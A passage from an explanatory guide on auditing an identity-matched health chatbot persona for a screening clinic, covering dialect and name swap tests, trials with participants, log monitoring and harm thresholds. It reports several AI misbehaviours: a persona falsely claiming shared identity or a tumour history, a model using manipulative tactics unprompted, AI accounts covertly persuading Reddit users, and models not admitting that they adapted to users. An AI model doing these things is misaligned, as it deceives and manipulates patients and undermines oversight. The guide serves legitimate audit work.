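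The auditor should count claims of membership and experience separately from disclosures. Diep's scoring counted a reply as a disclosure even if the model stayed in character. By that standard, Denise could pass by saying she is an AI, even if she also claimed that a mammogram saved her life.

The strength of a clean result also depends on the number of conversations tested. If an auditor finds no false claims in *n* independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 clean conversations, it could be 1%. If a clinic messages 50,000 women a year, up to 500 of them could be told about an invented tumour. The audit will also miss any false claims that its questions don't prompt.

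### Send pairs of patients

The next check tests whether the bot infers a patient's identity, by sending it messages from invented patients who differ only in their name or dialect. This method comes from the matched-guise test, which *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces to 1960. In that test, listeners heard the same passage in two accents and answered questions about the speakers, so any difference in their answers reflected their attitudes to the accents.

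Researchers later tried this on language models, using written dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that models that hadn't been told anyone's race matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, these models also chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used African American English.

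For the clinic, the auditor could send the question "Can this lump wait until Thursday?" under the names Emily and Lakisha, and then in two dialects. The replies might differ in the persona's face, tone or advice. A different face would show that the software is guessing who the patient is. It would be more serious if the advice changed.

#### Names and real writing

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used name swaps on a very large scale. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They then used a language model to check pairs of replies for harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because chance will sometimes produce such a pair, they subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype. They detected harmful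 gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, though the rate exceeded 2% for stories written by an older model.

This method is precise, but it covers only the opening message, because a different reply would have led the user to write something else next. The language model's ratings agreed less with human ratings on race than on gender, which is a problem when auditing Denise. A name also conveys little of what people reveal about themselves in their writing.

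In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same factual question to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. On almost half of the medical questions, Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and White users. Overall, the model was more likely to advise Black users than White users to seek care.

The problem may be smaller than "almost half" suggests. The researchers deliberately kept the medical questions on which the model was least certain, and even small differences count as statistically significant in a sample this large. The conversations also covered different subjects, so some of the difference may come from what people discussed rather than how they wrote. An auditor can use name swaps for a controlled comparison and real writing for a realistic one, and should worry most about differences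 that appear in both.

#### Test formats and measures

The test format can also affect how much bias an audit finds. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but one was in African American English and the other in standard English. The models showed more bias against African American English when they saw both tweets together than when they saw each one separately. For one model, the average effect size grew by about 52%.

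Denise talks to one patient at a time, so the auditor should normally send the paired messages separately. If the clinic also uses the model to decide who gets Thursday's places, the auditor needs to run a side-by-side test as well.

An average can hide unfair treatment, because a model that favours Emily on some questions and Lakisha on others may show no difference overall. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the sizes of the gaps, ignoring direction. This average will be above zero even for a fair model, since replies vary by chance. The auditor can allow for this by sending the model some pairs of identical patients and using their average gap as the baseline.

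Some differences between replies are legitimate. A patient who writes that she distrusts hospitals may need a different answer from one who doesn't, but her race alone is no reason to assume distrust. A clinic could separate the effects of race and stated distrust with the design that Fu and colleagues used for political identity and opinion, but people should check the scoring. In that study, three models scored the answers. Their scores correlated closely for a model's initial position (at least 0.91), but much less for how far it shifted when given both the user's identity and opinion (0.38 to 0.76), and an audit is mainly concerned with that shift.

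#### Longer conversations

Testing a persona with single questions can miss inferences about a user's identity that build up over a conversation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated users who introduced themselves and then asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and personal traits. Three open-weight models inferred users' identities from stereotyped topics. These stereotypes could override what a user had said about their gender, for example when a man talked about designing clothes.

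The auditor should therefore include patients whose interests don't fit the stereotype of their group, and give each several turns of conversation. Asking the model whether it has adapted to the patient is no substitute, since models in earlier research cited by Neplenbroek and colleagues did not acknowledge doing so.

If the advice does change, the developer can separate the content from the style. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes a system that removes irrelevant identity cues from the question, writes the answer, and then adjusts the style to the user. In medicine, it is hard to decide which cues are irrelevant. Age and family history affect when a woman should have a mammogram, so a system that removed them would give every woman the same advice, which would be wrong for some.

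### Run a swap test with people

Measuring the effect on patients requires a swap test, in which women get the same words from either the unnamed bot or Denise. Some of the advice should be correct and some incorrect, and the main result is how often the women accept each kind from each bot.

The video quiz by Basoah and colleagues is a useful template. Participants relied slightly less on an agent that used African American English than on one that did not. The researchers told participants they would earn points for accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, which discouraged them from accepting everything, although nobody actually kept score. Each participant used both agents, in varying order. A test of Denise would need suggestions that contain actual answers, some of them wrong.

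#### Why a trust score is not enough

Asking women how much they trust Denise is quicker but can mislead a clinic, because their trust could rise whether her advice was good or bad, and it can fail to reflect a change in behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either played the part of a language model in training or watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade each of them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause or book a certain hotel. The role-players had 42% lower odds of complying, but their trust in AI had fallen by about as much as the other group's, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the benefit.

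People also find it hard to tell whether an adviser deserves their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answers. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they were no better at resisting the AI that was always wrong than the one that was right. Patients rarely find out quickly whether a chatbot was right about a lump, so the swap test should withhold the answers until the end.

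#### A worked example

Suppose 1,600 women take part, with 400 in each combination of persona and correctness, and each judges one piece of advice. (The figures are invented.)

| | Unnamed bot | Denise | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept correct advice | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Accept incorrect advice | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Discernment | 30 points | 26 points | −4 |

Denise made the women more likely to accept correct advice, but increased their acceptance of mistakes even more, so they became slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. If the clinic had tested only correct advice, Denise would have looked like a success, and a trust score would probably have given the same impression.

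The 12-point rise is clear, because its margin of error is only about 7 points:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 400 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.07

The 4-point fall in discernment is not clear. It depends on all four percentages, each with its own sampling error, so its margin is about 9 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, the clinic would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.871 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 4,270

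women in each combination, or about 17,000 in total. (To get 0.871, multiply each of the four acceptance rates by the corresponding refusal rate and add the results.)

The clinic could reduce this number by having each woman judge ten pieces of advice, five of them wrong. If the answers were independent, about 850 women per persona would be enough. The clinic would need more if women differ a lot in how well they spot mistakes, since asking each woman more questions doesn't average out differences between women.

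Whether Denise is worth using also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If 90% of it is correct, then for every 100 pieces of advice, using her adds 7.2 acceptances of good advice (0.9 × 8) and 1.2 acceptances of bad advice (0.1 × 12). Matching is a net benefit only if the harm from accepting a piece of bad advice is less than 6 times the benefit from accepting a piece of good advice (7.2 ÷ 1.2). At 99% accuracy the limit would be 66 times, and at 80% it would be 2.7 times.

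A mistaken reminder may lead a woman to make an unnecessary phone call, a harm that is probably well under the limit. If the bot wrongly tells her that a growing lump can wait, the harm could be far above the limit. Discernment weights both kinds of acceptance equally, so the auditor should report all four rates and let readers apply their own weights.

Women in the test would have to judge advice given to an invented patient, because it would be unethical to give them wrong advice about their own lumps. They might judge it less carefully than they would advice about their own. The auditor should also use several faces for Denise, in case one photograph is unusually likeable.

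### What manipulation tests add

Google DeepMind has run much larger experiments on its own model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India learn about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the rest read cards that favoured one side. Participants then made decisions that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, which didn't exist.

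In the policy experiment, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the instructions did not make it significantly more persuasive, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. A clinic therefore can't estimate Denise's influence by counting the manipulative phrases in her messages. Counting them is still worthwhile because they may be wrong whether or not they persuade.

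The model also had the most influence on investments and the least on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those for participants in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Denise's swap test should therefore use health advice and people like the clinic's own patients, and include a plain page of information for comparison. The DeepMind experiments did not vary the model's apparent identity, so they provide a method for testing identity matching but no evidence of its effect.

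### Tell participants about the match

After the test, the auditor tells each woman why she saw that particular face and which advice was wrong, then lets her change her decision or withdraw her data. The auditor can then check whether Denise still influences the women after full disclosure.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gave participants a similar chance to withdraw. In the study, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice over five days. One version drew on a survey about the user, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third did neither. Afterwards, the researchers told participants which version they had used and let them delete their survey answers and chats. The manipulation experiments went further and made participants watch a video and pass a quiz about what had happened. The quiz is a sensible addition because participants who haven't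 understood the explanation can't really object to what was done.

Some people change their minds whenever someone asks them twice, so women who used the unnamed bot should also get an explanation and a chance to reconsider. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 9% of Denise's group reverse a decision about correct advice after learning of the match, compared with 4% of the other group. The extra five points would suggest that about one woman in twenty had relied on the match and rejected its influence once she knew about it.

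The auditor should count withdrawals before deleting anything. Otherwise the results would leave out the women who objected most and make Denise look more acceptable than she was. Even a full count will miss women who are too polite to complain or don't realise that the face influenced them.

Participants should also agree to the experiment beforehand, unlike the Reddit users whom AI accounts secretly tried to persuade. They can do this without being told its purpose. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that some deception was necessary and promised a full explanation at the end. Such consent is reasonable for volunteers judging an invented case, but a clinic could not use it to send its patients wrong advice.

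### Have community members review samples

Community members who helped to design Denise should also read her transcripts, because they may notice stereotypes and inauthentic wording that the other checks miss. The clinic should pay them and give them a random sample of transcripts as well as the worst ones. If the clinic picks the sample itself, it may show them only Denise's best work.

Reviewers should also see some transcripts from the unnamed bot, without being told which is which. This would help separate objections to Denise from objections to the advice. They should also see pairs of replies from the name and dialect checks, because a reply to Lakisha may seem polite until someone compares it with the reply to Emily.

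A small panel misses some minority objections and can't judge how Denise affects people's decisions. But its members can say whether they want her at all, and the clinic should ask them before it pays for a large experiment.

### Monitor the logs after release

Patients will ask questions that no auditor thought of, so some problems will appear only after release. The clinic should track which patients get which face, how often Denise claims to belong to a group or to have had an experience, and how often clinicians find her advice wrong. It can also repeat the name swap on patients' opening messages. Eloundou and colleagues designed their method partly for this kind of monitoring, and removed personal details before the language model read the chats.

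A language model can search the logs for false claims, but people have to check its accuracy. In the manipulation experiments, Akbulut and colleagues tested their automatic rater against 5,401 human and expert judgements on 499 replies. They used it only on the policy conversations because they had not validated it for the other subjects. A rater that detects appeals to fear in political arguments may miss a false claim of shared identity, such as "we Black women" in a reminder.

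The clinic should keep giving some patients the unnamed bot as a comparison group, since people's attitudes can change simply as they get used to a chatbot. In the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues found that closeness and perceived usefulness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the comparison group, the clinic might wrongly attribute patients' growing warmth towards Denise to her persona.

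The clinic can learn little from chat logs about women who never reply, or who follow bad advice and do not complain. To find them, it would have to compare the chats with later medical records, which would require stricter privacy safeguards and probably the patients' permission.

### Where simulated users help

A developer can cheaply have one language model play thousands of patients while another plays Denise. This works well for checking whether she ever claims to have had a tumour, because any such claim is a real fault even when the patient is simulated. It is much less useful for estimating how often real patients would hear the claim or what they would do about it.

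*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer service tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated the AI agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English, who are among the people a matched persona is most likely to address. In DeepMind's tests, simulated conversations also inflated the rate of manipulative tactics.

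*MirrorBench* (2026) lists other common faults, including long-windedness and drifting out of character. It also cites a project in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and writing documents. A simulated Black patient would be built from the same stereotypes the audit is meant to find, so her approval of Denise would mean very little.

### Give outside auditors access

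Much of the research described here comes from companies that test their own models. That doesn't make it wrong, and DeepMind's researchers did report that their model used manipulative tactics without being told to. But outsiders can't always repeat the work. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody else can reproduce their exact results, because the chats are private. They did publish the format in which ChatGPT receives information about a user, so that others can run similar tests.

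A clinic's outside auditor needs the system prompt, the rules that assign faces, a test account that accepts invented patients, and logs with the names removed. An auditor who can only chat with Denise could still ask the questions and swap the names, but might never discover that her face depends on the ethnicity field. Reading a model's internal guesses about the user, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

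The auditor also needs the authority to act on the results and the right information to do it. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that people may have the power to stop a system but lack the information to use that power. A nurse who can switch off a persona but sees only booking figures is in that position.

### Decide who sets the threshold

Somebody has to decide how much harm is too much, and the choice of rule can determine the result. If Denise passes unless the test finds a significant fall in discernment, she would pass with 400 women per cell, and even more easily with 40. That rule would reward clinics for running experiments too small to detect harm.

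A better rule would require evidence that any fall is smaller than an agreed limit, say five points. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 5, so Denise would fail. The clinic would have a reason to run a larger study, because she could pass only with a precise estimate.

The limit should also reflect the harm at stake. The sample size in the five-day study was based on a smallest effect of interest of 0.30 standard deviations, which may be reasonable for questionnaires about closeness. But the 12-point rise in accepted mistakes is only about 0.24 standard deviations, so by the same standard it would be too small to matter. The EU's ban on manipulation also sets a high threshold, because it requires significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues chose to measure lesser effects in their manipulation experiments, partly because small harms to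 individuals can add up to a large one.

The clinic shouldn't set the limit alone, because it benefits when more women attend, and neither should the company that sells the persona. Doctors can estimate how much harm a wrong answer about a lump could do. Patients can better judge how much of that risk they would accept in return for more women getting screened, though they may disagree. An outside body should publish the limit before the test begins, so nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

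Few clinics could recruit 17,000 women, but several could share a trial if they use the same persona for the same purpose. A clinic that can't join a shared trial could limit Denise to reminders that its staff have checked, which would contain little incorrect advice for patients to accept.
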